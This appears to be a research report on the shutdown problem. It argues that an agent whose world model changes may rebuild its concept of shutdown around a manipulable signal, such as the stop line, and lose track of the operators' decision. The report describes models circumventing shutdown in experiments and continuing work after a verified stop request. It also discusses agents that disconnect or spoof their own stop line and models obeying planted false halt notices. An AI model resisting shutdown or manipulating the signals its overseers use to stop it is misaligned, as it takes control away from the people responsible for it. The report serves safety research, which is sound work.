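# When a rebuilt concept of shutdown attaches to a signal the agent can manipulate

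## The shutdown event and the chain of signals that reports it

The shutdown problem is how to design an artificial agent that stops when the people responsible for it tell it to, and does its job competently the rest of the time. An agent is any system that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal, such as a warehouse robot or a language model that edits files and runs programs. The problem hardly exists for simple machines, since someone can cut the power. It arises once a system can represent the fact that someone may stop it and act on that fact.

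Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) gave the problem its best-known formal statement in *Corrigibility*. They imagined an agent that has a shutdown button and acts to maximise the expected value of a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome. They looked for a utility function that would meet five demands. The agent should shut down when someone presses the button, have no incentive to prevent the press, have no incentive to cause it, ensure that any agents it builds also obey shutdown commands, and otherwise carry out its ordinary task. They knew of no function that met all five. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, uses a looser version that replaces the button with a "shutdown request", which operators may make in any way they like.

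An agent can have a reason to avoid shutdown without fearing death. If its goal is to sort as many parcels as possible, it will sort more by staying on, and the same reasoning applies to almost any goal that the agent can serve better by continuing to act. But, as Thorstad points out, an agent may have several goals at once, including respect for human wishes, and what serves one goal may not serve the whole set. The argument therefore shows that the agent has a reason to avoid shutdown, but other reasons may outweigh it.

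Models' compliance with shutdown has varied across experiments. Thorstad describes a study by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues in which models worked through a list of maths problems and learned partway through that requesting the next problem would trigger their own shutdown. The three most capable models got round the shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs, though researchers at Google DeepMind later eliminated the behaviour in three leading models by telling them exactly how to comply. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted stop requests into recorded work sessions and gave seven recent models a tool for checking the sender's signature. The models failed to comply in 0.8% to 3.6% of cases, depending on the set of tasks. In some of those cases, the agent confirmed that the request was genuine but carried on, citing unfinished work.

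Those figures concern whether an agent obeys the order to stop. An agent can also go wrong earlier, if its rule treats the wrong event in the world as that order.

### World models and events

To have a rule about an event, an agent needs some way of representing that event, which its world model provides. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, notes that researchers apply the term "world model" to video generators, learned simulators and much else, and defines it broadly as a learned representation of some aspects of an environment's structure, state or dynamics that helps with understanding, prediction or decisions. The important part for shutdown is the set of things and relations the agent uses to represent and predict the world, which philosophers call an ontology. One agent's model of an office might contain people, desks and intentions, while another's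 contains only patterns of pixels and the regularities between them.

The standard mathematical setting, the partially observable Markov decision process, separates the state of the world, which the agent does not see directly, from what the agent observes. At each step, the agent receives an observation whose probability depends on the state, then acts, and the next state depends on the present state and the action. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) concludes that a competent agent needs an internal model of the hidden state, of how observations arise from it, and of what actions do to it. An operator's decision to stop the agent is part of the hidden state, and a reading on one of the agent's inputs is an observation. The agent can infer the decision from the reading only by using its model of how such readings come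 about.

An agent can have a world model even if its builders did not label any component as one. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that any agent that performs well enough across a sufficiently varied set of multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment, and that this model can be reconstructed from the agent's behaviour. The proof assumes that the agent observes the whole state, so it does not cover worlds where a decision and its report can differ. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to worlds with hidden states. But an accurate predictive model does not determine which of its items a given goal refers to.

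A shutdown rule has the form "if this happens, stop". The shutdown event is whatever "this" refers to, which is the condition for shutting down in the agent's goal or rule. *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (2017) defines an event as a function that assigns a number between 0 and 1 to every complete history of observations and actions. The number can be read as the probability that the event happened in that history. For "the stop input read 1 at noon", it is always 0 or 1, and the agent can look it up in its records. For "the operators decided to stop me", it usually lies somewhere in between, and the agent must use what it knows about operators, buttons and wires to work it out. Both are events under this definition, but they can have different values for the same history, and the rule has to name one of them.

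### The trigger in the 2015 model

Soares and colleagues define the shutdown event by what the agent observes, in a model with three steps. The agent first takes an action, a₁. The programmers then press the button or leave it alone, and the agent makes a single observation, o, from a finite set O of possible observations. Finally, the agent takes a second action, a₂. A subset of O, written Press, contains the observations that indicate a pressed button, and the shutdown event occurs when o is in Press. In that case, the agent uses a utility function that rewards shutting down, with a correction meant to leave it indifferent to the press. Otherwise, it uses the utility function for its ordinary task.

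The full utility function is U(a₁, o, a₂), where a₁ is the agent's first action, o is its observation and a₂ is its second action. In the model, the agent's beliefs consist of the probability of each observation given the first action. The model has no variable for what the programmers decided or for the physical button, whose press is represented only by the observation that indicates it. The programmers might decide to stop the agent and press the button, or a short circuit might produce the same observation. If the agent's actions are also the same in both cases, U must give them the same value, because its arguments are identical.

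Soares and colleagues describe such a case, in which an agent builds a tiny arm to press its own shutdown button if a coin lands tails. The arm's press produces an observation in Press, just as a programmer's would, and the agent's utility function switches in the same way.

This is a reasonable simplification, since the paper studies how to combine two utility functions and can assume for that purpose that the observation reports the press correctly and that the programmers press when they mean to. But the paper's informal aim is broader than its formal trigger. The agent should tolerate or assist the programmers' *attempts* to turn it off, and should tend to repair a broken shutdown button or at least report the fault. A button is broken when its signal no longer follows what the programmers do, and a rule that mentions only the signal cannot describe that as a fault.

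Other sources also describe shutdown by naming the device. Arbital's *Utility indifference*, a page from a wiki on AI alignment, poses the "switch problem" of making an AI change from one utility function to another when a button is pressed. The EU AI Act requires that people be able to interrupt high-risk systems "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure". Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, objects that the Act leaves open who may order the halt and on what evidence. Thorstad's "request" is closer than a button to what the operators have in mind, but a request still comes after the decision, and someone can make one without any decision behind it.

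### A chain of five links

In the example used from here on, an operator decides to stop an agent, says so aloud, and presses a button. The button sends a signal down a line, and the agent registers a reading. Normally all five events happen in that order within a few seconds, but any of the last four can happen without the one before it, or fail to happen after it.

| Link | How it can happen without the link before | How it can fail after the link before |
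|---|---|---|
| 1. The operator decides to stop the agent | (start of the chain) | (start of the chain) |
| 2. The operator says so | Someone plays a recording of the operator's voice | The operator decides, and a phone call interrupts before a word is out |
| 3. The operator presses the button | A hand slips while reaching for a cup | The operator announces the stop and hits the wrong button |
| 4. A signal travels down the line | A short circuit sends a pulse | The line has broken |
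| 5. The agent registers a reading | A faulty sensor reports a pulse that never came | The sensor misses the pulse |

Some of these breaks have close recorded counterparts. Perez cites an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges at the request of a stranger who had changed a display name to match the owner's. In a separate set of runs without the signature check, Biyani and colleagues planted a false notice in files and query results that models read during their tasks. The notice stated that a human overseer had requested an emergency halt. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped in 26 of 32 runs and Grok 4.6 in 15, while Fable 5 stopped once and Qwen 3.8 27B never. People can also cause the opposite break by failing to send a stop signal when one is needed. Perez recounts that for more than twenty minutes, riders at a station near Boston in February 2026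 passed a man caught in an escalator. Some were willing to help, but none of them pressed the marked stop button beside them.

Concluding that Gemini 3.1 Pro has a concept of shutdown that refers to text in a file would be a mistake, because an agent whose rule refers to the operator's decision can still be misled by a planted message into believing that the operator has decided. An error of belief differs from an error of concept in what happens when the agent learns that the message was planted. If its concept is decision-based, meaning that it refers to the operator's decision, the agent no longer has a reason to stop. If its concept is signal-based, the agent still has that reason, because its rule mentions only the signal, and the signal did occur. A signature check helps with the error of belief by tying a message to the holder of a key. It doesn't change what the agent's concept refers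 to, and someone with a stolen key can still sign a message that no operator decided to send.

### Distal and proximal

Psychologists of perception distinguish the distal stimulus, the object in the world, from the proximal stimulus, the light or sound that reaches the sense organ. By analogy, the distal event is the event that the shutdown concept is meant to pick out. Here it is the operator's decision, which is several causal steps away from the agent's inputs. A proximal correlate is anything nearer the agent's inputs that normally accompanies the distal event. The spoken sentence, the press, the signal and the reading are all proximal correlates of the decision, and the reading is the nearest to the agent. The press is upstream of the signal (earlier in the causal chain) and downstream of the decision (later in the chain).

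This report's use of "proximal" and "distal" clashes with Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing on the subject. Arbital's *Identifying causal goal concepts from sensory data* discusses how to teach an AI the concept of a strawberry when it receives only a pattern of pixels from a webcam. The teacher wants to convey that "a certain proximal cause" of the pixels is a strawberry. "Proximal" there describes the physical object behind the sense data, which is what the concept should refer to. In this report, the strawberry would be distal and the pixels proximal, which is nearly the reverse. "Upstream" and "downstream" do not cause this problem. Arbital's *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger* uses both words as this report does, in describing a chain that runs from a strawberry farm, through the strawberry and a person who looks at it, to that person's press of a labelling button.

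### The failure, and how it differs from a badly written rule

When an agent's world model changes and its old concept of shutdown no longer fits, the agent may rebuild the concept so that it refers to a proximal correlate of the operator's decision, such as the button signal, instead of the decision itself. The agent can then satisfy or avoid "shutdown" by acting on the correlate alone, whatever the operator has decided.

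A rule can also refer to the signal from the start, because its author wrote "stop when the stop input reads 1". The 2015 model is of this type, since its definition makes the trigger an observation. The remedy for a rule of this type is to write a better one.

This failure can occur in an agent whose rule was adequate when its designers wrote it. Suppose the agent's early world model has a single item, "the operators stop me", which it uses to predict that its work will end. The model has no separate items for a decision, a voice, a hand, a line or a register, so the rule "stop when the operators stop me" is as exact as the model allows, and the agent does what the designers intended in every situation it meets. Later the agent learns how offices and electronics work. Its new model contains all five links as separate items, and none of them clearly matches the old one, so the rule must be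 redefined before it can apply. The error enters during this redefinition, long after anyone last checked the rule.

Arbital describes the same timing in the strawberry example. If an AI understands only strawberries during its development and later comes to understand the psychology of the person labelling them, the unwanted concept becomes an issue only then, when the AI is already far more capable.

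The designers had to write the original rule in terms that the agent's model contained, and the model did not yet distinguish the decision from the signal. No wording in those terms would have let them specify one rather than the other. They could perhaps have said more about what they meant, so the objection that the rule was badly written all along has some merit. But inspecting the original rule would not have revealed the mistake, because the rule did not yet contain it.

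## Rebuilding the concept after the agent's world model changes

The agent's old world model represented shutdown as a single item, "the operators stop me." Its new model contains operators, voices, hands and wires, but its rule still refers to the old item. Philosophers call this an ontological shift, a change of world model that leaves an old concept with no obvious counterpart in the new one. The agent must either redefine the concept or abandon it.

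### Reduction and elimination

Heat is the usual example of a concept that survived such a shift. Early physicists explained heat as a fluid called caloric, which flowed from hot bodies to cold ones. Later physicists found that heat consists of the disordered motion of molecules. They kept the concept of heat but dropped caloric, because nothing in the molecular account resembles it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Eliminative Materialism* makes the same distinction, using light and demons as examples. When light turned out to be electromagnetic radiation, nobody concluded that light didn't exist. But people stopped believing in demons, because nothing in modern accounts of schizophrenia or Tourette's syndrome resembles a malevolent spirit. In the philosopher Steven Savitt's terms, the change in the theory of light was ontologically conservative and the rejection of demons was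 ontologically radical.

A single discovery can preserve one concept and abolish another. The molecular account of heat kept heat but abolished caloric, because "caloric" carried a theory of what heat had to be. David Lewis proposed a test for such cases. He treated an everyday mental term as describing a role, meaning the causes and effects something must have for the term to apply to it. If nothing comes close to filling the role, the term refers to nothing. Lewis's test leaves open how close is close enough, and W. V. O. Quine doubted that explaining mental states as bodily states differed in any interesting way from abolishing them. The difference matters in practice for an agent with a shutdown rule, because if the agent concludes that operators never decide anything, the rule "stop when the operators decide to stop me" remains in place but never triggers.

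### The decision as neural activity

Churchland, in *Eliminative Materialism and the Propositional Attitudes*, predicted that neuroscience would show common-sense psychology to be a radically false theory, which would be "displaced, rather than smoothly reduced". If that prediction covers decisions, the agent's new world model could drop the operator's decision as something that doesn't exist, just as scientific theories dropped demons.

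An agent whose new model represents the operator as a network of neurons would find activity spread over many places and over time. *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* pooled recordings from many laboratories of mice doing a standard perceptual task, and found activity throughout the brain that correlated with some aspect of the task. On the traditional view, deliberation ends all at once, when a neural signal reaches a fixed bound. That would at least give the agent a specific moment to identify. *Graded decisions in the human brain* describes recent criticism of that view and alternative models without a bound.

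*Motor Preparation Tracks Decision Boundary Crossing Rather Than Accumulated Evidence* reports brain-wave recordings from people judging time intervals. A signal associated with preparing to move marked their commitment to a choice, whereas in ordinary perceptual decisions the same signal follows the gradual build-up of evidence. A sharp marker of commitment may therefore exist for only some decisions.

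A neural event that can be clearly dated may also be the wrong event. In Benjamin Libet's experiments, people became aware of deciding to flex a finger several hundred milliseconds after a slow build-up of brain activity had begun. *The performance of mind* points out that the participants had formed the intention to move before the build-up, so only their awareness of the exact timing came late. An operator might similarly decide at noon to stop the agent at three o'clock. The neural activity at three would then determine the exact moment she pressed the button, but she would have decided to press it three hours earlier.

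The decision survives these findings by Lewis's test. Its role is to arise from the operators' reasons for wanting the agent off, to produce the sentence and the press, and to lead to a second attempt if the first one fails. A process spread over many neurons and several seconds can do that. The neuroscience casts doubt only on the added theory that a decision is a single event with an exact time. That theory could be dropped without giving up the decision, just as physicists dropped caloric and kept heat.

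In a milder kind of elimination, scientists drop a category without denying that its members exist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of "weed", which refers to real plants but groups them in a way that botanists cannot use. Paul Griffiths makes a similar case against "emotion", which covers both automatic reactions such as fear and slower states such as shame. "Decision" may be like this too, if the resolution at noon and the trigger at three have little in common. But an agent can follow a rule about decisions even if neuroscientists have stopped using the word, just as a gardener can follow an instruction to pull up the weeds.

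### Yudkowsky's argument for rescue

To rescue a concept is to redefine it in the new world model so that it keeps its role in the agent's goals. In Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function*, Yudkowsky argues that this should be the default. He imagines that people valued warmth in the world for its own sake, not just the sensation of it, and that scientists then proved heat to be the motion of particles. He argues that someone who despaired that there is no heat after all would be confusing a fact with a value judgement. The universe contains no basic, indivisible heat, but nobody has to conclude that only basic heat is worth having. Water is still warm, and people can value whatever heat consists of as they valued heat before.

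An agent that reasons "there are no decisions, only neurons, so my rule no longer applies" makes the same mistake. The neurons are real, but the agent also assumes that only an indivisible decision could count as shutdown, which the designers never claimed.

Yudkowsky then compares three agents. The first is confused because its old feelings about warmth conflict with its new physics. The second has erased everything it felt about warmth. The third values molecular motion the way it used to value warmth. The second and third agents are both consistent, and neither has a reason to become like the other. Wanting to be consistent therefore doesn't give the confused agent a reason to choose one outcome over the other. Yudkowsky appeals instead to the intuitions it has before it resolves the conflict, by which ending up valuing nothing seems a poor outcome.

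This part of the argument applies poorly to machines. A person who has been talked out of valuing warmth still has the old feelings and can come to value it again, which Yudkowsky considers lucky. An agent that can rewrite its own goals may keep nothing comparable. Once it has deleted the shutdown term, arguments for rescue give it no reason to restore the term. If interruption would hinder its other goals, it also benefits from accepting the eliminative conclusion.

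Even an agent that accepts the argument may face what Yudkowsky calls a complex rescue. If people had lumped the heat of chilli peppers together with the heat of a fireplace, they would find two different physical things where they had one value, and would have to work out which of them inherits it. "The operators stop me" has more possible heirs than that:

- the resolution that the operators reach beforehand
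- the neural commitment or trigger just before they act
- their continuing readiness to try again until the agent stops
- the spoken sentence
- the press of the button
- the signal on the line
- the agent's reading
- the halt itself, since the old item also served to predict the end of work

One option in the chilli case, letting both kinds of warmth inherit the value, does not work well for shutdown. If any one item on the list is enough to count as shutdown, then a short circuit counts as shutdown. If all of them are required, a cut wire cancels the operators' decision.

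Yudkowsky imagines someone who had adopted the explicit theory that caloric fluid was the good thing about warmth. When the theory fails, that person could look for the nearest thing to caloric in the new physics, perhaps electricity, and value that instead. Or they could go back to the plain liking for warmth they had before the theory and attach it to molecular motion. Where the theory rested on a factual mistake, Yudkowsky finds going back more appealing because it departs less from the original feeling.

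The assumption that a decision has an exact time is a theory of this sort. An agent that re-anchors it will look for a single event with an exact time near the operators' behaviour, and the clearest one is the pulse on the stop line. An agent that goes back will instead ask what the rule was for before anyone assumed that decisions had exact times, and will find that it was there to let the operators stop the agent.

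Going back need not mean discarding everything explicit. Arbital gives the example of Alice, who believes in private property and then learns that her body exchanges atoms with the public air. She can keep her theory because it never depended on a mistake about atoms. Similarly, a provision that operators may stop the agent without giving reasons can carry over unchanged, because it does not depend on when a decision happens.

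People can go back to their feelings to rebuild a concept because those feelings came before their theories. A designed agent may have only its rule, since the intuition that produced the rule is in its designers' heads. Yudkowsky considers aliens that are built to obey a Hive Queen and then discover she is not omniscient. He says they would probably just ask her what to do. An agent could ask its operators, but their answer would reach it through another chain of signals.

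### De Blanc's map from new states to old

The argument for rescue gives a reason to look for a successor, but not a procedure for choosing one. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, De Blanc (2011) proposed such a procedure for partially observable models with a finite number of hidden states.

Call the old model O₀ and the new one O₁. The designers wrote a utility function U for the states of O₀. De Blanc constructs a map φ that takes each state of O₁ to a probability distribution over the states of O₀, and defines the new utility function as

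U′(x) = U(φ(x))

where x is a state of the new model. Since φ(x) may spread its probability over several old states, U(φ(x)) is the average of their utilities, weighted by those probabilities.

The choice of φ does the real work. De Blanc wants it to be as close as possible to an isomorphism, a perfect one-to-one match of structure, and adds a second map, φ⁻¹, that runs from old states to new ones and need not be an exact inverse. Each model should then be able to stand in for the other. Take a new state, translate it into the old model, let the old model predict the effect of an action, and translate the result back. The answer should agree with the new model's own prediction. The same should hold in the other direction, and the two models should also predict similar readings. De Blanc measures disagreement by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D, which is zero when two probability distributions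 are identical and grows as one becomes a worse substitute for the other. With T for the transition probabilities under action a, and A for the probabilities of readings, the maps should minimise

Σₐ D(T₁ᵃ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ᵃφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₐ D(T₀ᵃ ‖ φT₁ᵃφ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹)

De Blanc tried this on an agent that wants to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor. The agent believes the corridor has four squares, then learns it has five. The best of ten computer searches matched the ends of the new corridor with the ends of the old one and split the new middle square about equally between the two old middle squares. The new utility function gave 1 to the right-hand end and 0 to everything else, as one would hope.

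A shutdown version needs two old states, "at work" and "the operators stop me", and four new ones: neither decision nor signal, both, decision only, and signal only. The criterion can separate decision from signal even though one rarely occurs without the other, because D adds up the divergences state by state and gives no extra weight to common states. A state that the agent has met once counts as much as one it meets every day.

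Matching the two models' predicted readings ties the rebuilt concept to the signal rather than to the operators' decision. In "decision only", the line is silent and the new model predicts a reading of 0. Mapping that state to "at work" carries no penalty, because the old model predicts the same reading there. Mapping it to "the operators stop me" gives the opposite prediction, and the penalty is about 4.5 (using natural logarithms) if both models predict their readings with 99% confidence. In "signal only", the penalties are reversed, so that state is mapped to "the operators stop me".

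The transitions between states may favour the decision over the signal. Suppose operators whose press fails nearly always press again, so that "decision only" leads to "both" with probability 99% and otherwise to "neither". A stray pulse dies away, so "signal only" leads to "neither" with probability 99% and otherwise to "both". Every other state, old or new, persists with probability 99% and otherwise changes to its opposite. Mapping "decision only" to "at work" now adds a penalty of 4.5 for each action available to the agent, because the criterion sums over actions. If the two common states pair off in the obvious way and the agent has m actions, the best map counts "decision only" as "the operators stop me" with weight m/(m+1), and "signal only" with weight 1/(m+1). For an agent with two actions, a failed press counts as two-thirds of a shutdown and a short circuit as one-third.

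The map would be different if the operators ignored a failed press and accepted an accidental halt as though they had ordered it. The next state would then also follow the signal, and the old concept would map entirely onto the signal.

So the criterion can tell the decision from the signal, but for reasons that have little to do with what the designers meant. For example, if the agent had a third action, the failed press would count as three-quarters of a shutdown instead of two-thirds. The wording of the old rule can't help either, because de Blanc requires φ to depend only on the structure of the models and not on their labels. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and rejects defining goals over the agent's inputs, partly because an agent may try to manipulate a reward signal. Yet the terms that match readings tend to tie the shutdown concept to those same inputs.

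In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) ask when a concept is certain to survive translation. They consider two agents that make the same predictions about two observable quantities but explain them with different hidden variables. Each agent's variable must satisfy mediation, which means it accounts for the whole connection between the observables, so that they are independent given the variable. One agent can then guarantee that its variable is a function of the other's exactly when its variable also satisfies redundancy, which means that either observable alone is enough to work it out. Temperature approximately meets both conditions for separate portions of a gas, which may be part of why the concept of heat survived its shift so well.

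If the observables are the operator's spoken sentence and the button signal, the operator's decision nearly meets both conditions, provided that slips of the tongue and slips of the hand are unrelated. Unfortunately, so does the signal. An observable trivially mediates between itself and the other one, as Wentworth and Lorell note, and the sentence nearly always reveals whether there was a signal. Two variables that both nearly meet the conditions nearly determine each other, but this is measured by an average in which rare cases count for little. If the decision and the signal disagree once in a thousand occasions, knowing one leaves at most about 0.011 bits of uncertainty about the other. The theorem allows for a small remainder of this kind, which includes every case where a slipped hand or a broken line makes the signal differ from the decision.

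### Carnap's four criteria

These methods compare the structure of two models but don't consider what the concept was for. Rudolf Carnap put purpose first in what he called "explication", which replaces a vague concept with a more exact one that is fit for the same purposes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology* supplement to its entry on Carnap gives four criteria, all matters of degree. The new concept should be similar to the old one in its intended uses, exact (part of a clear and precise language), fruitful (useful in stating laws and connecting with established theories), and simple. The three main candidate concepts of shutdown score roughly as follows.

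| | Decision | Utterance | Signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity | High: agrees with the designers even when the line is cut | Middling: misses a silent press and counts a recording | Middling: right on ordinary days, wrong in every fault |
| Exactness | Low: no agreed start, and the agent must infer it | Middling: the words are definite, but people quote and joke | High: a voltage at a recorded time |
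| Fruitfulness | High for predicting what the operators will do next | Middling: predicts a press | High for predicting the agent's own inputs |
| Simplicity | Low: needs a model of people | Middling: needs a model of language | High: needs one variable |

The signal is clearly more exact and simpler than the decision. Which of the two is more fruitful depends on what the agent wants to predict. The decision is clearly better only on similarity, and the cases that give it this advantage are rare. An agent that added up the scores would therefore choose the signal, and a learner that fits its concept to past data has a separate, statistical reason to do the same.

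Carnap would not have added the criteria together. He used simplicity only to choose between candidates that already satisfy the other criteria. The only essential requirement for exactness is that the new concept be more precise than the old one. "The operators have settled on stopping the agent and have not called it off" is already more precise than "the operators stop me", so the new concept does not need the further precision of a voltage.

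Similarity offers limited protection, however, because Carnap allowed considerable differences between old and new concepts. Biologists stopped classifying whales as fish, although whales had been clear members of that class, because the new classification served research better. An agent could stop counting cases where shutdown was decided but the line was dead as shutdowns, and defend the change on the same ground.

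A step before the scoring blocks that move. Carnap wanted people to clarify the old concept first, with examples and informal explanations that single out the intended use. For shutdown, the examples would include a broken button. Someone has to supply these examples because, on Carnap's view, no replacement is correct in itself, and people must judge its usefulness from outside the language that frames it.

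Clarifying a concept may also show that one word should be replaced by two. Carnap distinguished two senses of "confirmed", one meaning that a hypothesis is probable given the evidence and the other that the evidence has made it more probable. Confusing them had led to the absurd result that every hypothesis confirms every other. An agent could similarly keep one concept for the operators' decision to stop it and another for the arrival of a stop signal, and treat the signal as evidence of the decision.

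### Operationalism

The physicist Percy Bridgman's view of concepts would give a principled reason to choose the signal. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009), he wrote in 1927 that "we mean by any concept nothing more than a set of operations". Measuring a street with a rod and measuring the distance to the moon with light are different operations, so strictly they give two concepts of length. Scientists may use one name for both as long as the results agree wherever both methods apply. On this view, an agent that detects shutdown by reading its stop line would mean by "shutdown" whatever that procedure detects.

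The standard objection to Bridgman's view is that it makes a measuring procedure valid by definition. If length is whatever the rod measures, nobody can ask whether the rod measures it well, and the same problem arises if shutdown is whatever the stop line indicates. A short circuit on the line then counts as a real shutdown, while an operator who presses a dead button has not tried to stop the agent under the agent's concept. Carl Hempel added that Bridgman's view would break science into an endless number of concepts. An agent would likewise have three kinds of shutdown for a button, a voice command and a typed message, which share a name only because their results have agreed so far.

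Bridgman later admitted that his statement went too far when taken out of context. Psychologists kept a milder version of the idea. Edward Tolman measured hunger in rats by the time since their last feeding, without denying that hunger was a feeling. The philosopher Uljana Feest reads such definitions as partial and temporary statements of what researchers will accept as an indicator. An agent can likewise use a stop signal as its usual indicator of a decision, and can stop relying on the signal when it learns that the line is faulty.

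### The change-of-subject objection

Peter Strawson objected that Carnap's method changes the subject instead of solving the philosophical problem. Carnap replied that many such problems came from the vagueness of ordinary language, and that if a problem vanished when stated more precisely, it had not been a real one. That reply does not help with shutdown, because operators who want to turn off a machine have a real problem that remains after the agent redefines its terms.

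Belleri (2021), in *Downplaying the change of subject objection to conceptual engineering*, illustrates the objection with a philosopher, Erika, who asks whether free will is compatible with determinism. She changes her definition of free will from the capacity to do otherwise to being the sole source of one's actions, then answers yes. A critic can object that she has answered a different question. Similarly, an agent that has redefined shutdown as a pulse on the line could report, truthfully by its own definition, that it has never ignored a shutdown, and its operators couldn't tell from this whether it had ignored them.

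Some philosophers reply that a concept stays the same as long as its function does. Sally Haslanger argues that "family" now covers more kinds of household but still serves to track how people coordinate domestic life. Belleri objects that one can describe a function coarsely or finely, and that the evidence does not settle which description is right. Perhaps the older concept served to track domestic life within a legal system centred on marriage, and that function no longer exists.

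Shutdown has the same ambiguity. Its function could be to tell the agent when to halt, which a signal-based concept preserves, or to give the operators control over when the agent halts, which a signal-based concept loses as soon as the line fails. No particular person gave "family" its function, but identifiable people design shutdown rules and write down their reasons, which are evidence of the function they intended. Soares and colleagues wanted an agent that would tend to repair a broken shutdown button, and that wish makes sense only if the function was control.

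Belleri answers that the subject can change without harm if a single goal unifies the inquiry. In 2006, astronomers knowingly revised "planet" because the old usage would have included dozens of bodies like Pluto, making the word useless for classification. Their revision served their own goal. With shutdown, the agent revises the concept but the goal belongs to the operators, so the agent could pursue a continuous inquiry of its own while the operators lost what they cared about.

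McPherson and Plunkett (2021), in *Topic Continuity in Conceptual Engineering and Beyond*, propose that what counts as keeping the topic should depend on what matters in the context. *What Topic Continuity Problem?* (2022) adds that people can replace a concept and keep the topic, depending on what the topic is and whether they replace a conceptual tool or a conceptual role. A new definition of shutdown replaces the tool, while the role is the operators' control over the agent. What the new definition must preserve depends on the operators' interests.

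The new concept can leave out the exact moment, cover voice commands as well as buttons, and settle cases that the old one left vague, such as an operator who has half made up her mind. It might refer to something other than a decision, since some theories of consent place a person's authority in what they communicate. But whether a shutdown event has occurred must still depend on the operators, and it must be possible for the agent's inputs to be wrong about it. The agent must be able to conclude that silence is misleading when the operators have decided but the line is dead, and that a pulse is false when a short circuit sent it and nobody intended it. It can't conclude either if its concept of shutdown refers to the signal itself.

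## Why fitting the record favours the signal over the decision

An agent that has to rebuild its concept of shutdown usually has a record of past cases, and an obvious way to choose the new concept is to pick the candidate that fits the record best. The agent made that record by watching its own stop input, so the operators' decisions were recorded only when they reached that input through the button and the line. The signal will therefore nearly always fit the record better than the decision does, even if the designers meant the concept to refer to the decision.

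### Labels at the end of a causal chain

Yudkowsky made the general argument in 2016 in Arbital's *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger*. In its strawberry example, one person puts objects in front of a webcam, and another presses a button whenever she sees a strawberry.

Her press is the last step in the causal chain, and the AI's labels record only that step. Similarly, a record of shutdowns contains only the agent's reading of the signal.

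Errors can enter at any step in the chain that produces a label, and an error affects only the steps after it. In Yudkowsky's example, the second person slips on a banana peel and accidentally labels a scarf as a strawberry. A concept that refers to pressure on the button explains that label, but concepts that refer to strawberries or to her beliefs do not. The button concept also covers the ordinary cases, because real strawberries lead to pressure on the button too. A concept that refers to a later step can therefore account for everything that a concept of an earlier step gets right, plus the errors that the earlier one can't predict.

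Yudkowsky concludes that the most accurate concept will be whatever causes the button to go down. This holds if the AI understands the whole chain and chooses its concept purely for predictive accuracy.

The agent's own experiments make this problem worse. If the AI presses the button itself while the pedestal is empty, the press is recorded as a strawberry, which seems to confirm that only the button counts. Likewise, if an agent sends a pulse down its own stop line while the operators are away, its record will show a shutdown that they never decided on. If it disconnects the line, their next decision to shut it down will not be recorded. According to Yudkowsky, such an experiment interferes with the channel that was supposed to carry information about the intended concept.

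### A record of 1,000 intervals

Suppose an agent has recorded 1,000 intervals of work and labelled each by whether a stop signal arrived. Signals arrived in 40 intervals. In 38 of them the operators had decided to stop the agent, and in the other two someone had pressed the button by accident. In two more intervals the operators decided to stop the agent and pressed the button, but the line had broken. The signal therefore fits all 1,000 labels, four more than the decision does.

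A standard way to compare the two concepts is to ask how probable each makes the record. Each concept gets a small error rate e, the chance that a label differs from what the concept implies. If a concept disagrees with k of the 1,000 labels, its log-likelihood (the natural logarithm of the probability it gives the record) is

(1000 − k) ln(1 − e) + k ln e

The signal scores about −1.0 with an error rate of 0.001, and the decision scores about −26.1 with an error rate of 0.004, which matches its four errors. The difference corresponds to odds of roughly 8 × 10¹⁰ to 1 in favour of the signal. Each of the four disagreements contributes a factor of about 250. The other 996 intervals together contribute a factor of about 20, because the decision's higher error rate makes every correct label slightly less probable. An agent that initially considered the decision a million times more likely would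 still favour the signal by about 80,000 to 1.

Suppose auditors ask the operators what they intended and correct the four labels. The table gives the scores before and after the audit. It includes the press, which lies between the decision and the signal, with an error rate of 0.002.

| Candidate for "shutdown" | Errors before audit | Log-likelihood before | Errors after audit | Log-likelihood after |
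|---|---|---|---|---|
| The operators' decision | 4 | −26.1 | 0 | −1.0 |
| The press | 2 | −14.4 | 2 | −14.4 |
| The signal | 0 | −1.0 | 4 | −26.1 |
| Whatever the record ends up showing | 0 | −1.0 | 0 | −1.0 |

The decision now beats the signal by the same margin, so the audit counts heavily against the plain signal. The agent could patch the signal concept by listing four exceptions, but picking out four intervals from 1,000 takes about 35 bits. The penalty for the four errors was only about 36 bits, so under a preference for short descriptions the patched version would do little better than the plain one.

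The concept in the bottom row needs no exceptions. It picked out the signal before the audit, and now it picks out the auditors' verdict. The audit lengthens the causal chain, but the labels still come from the end of it. If the auditors make a single mistake, perhaps because an operator claims that a slip was deliberate, the record favours their verdict over the decision by about 1,000 to 1. Arbital anticipates this problem with the example of a third person who can override the second person's labels, but whom the AI could model and manipulate too.

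Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, describe the same problem in an AI that guards a diamond and predicts what a camera will show. People watch the videos and label whether the diamond is safe, and a second component, the reporter, learns to answer that question. The designers want a "direct translator", which reports what the AI has worked out about the diamond, but they may get a "human simulator", which reports what a person watching the video would believe. If the labellers ever make a mistake, training favours the human simulator, because the simulator reproduces the mistake. If they never do, the two reporters give identical answers throughout training, so the labels can't distinguish them.

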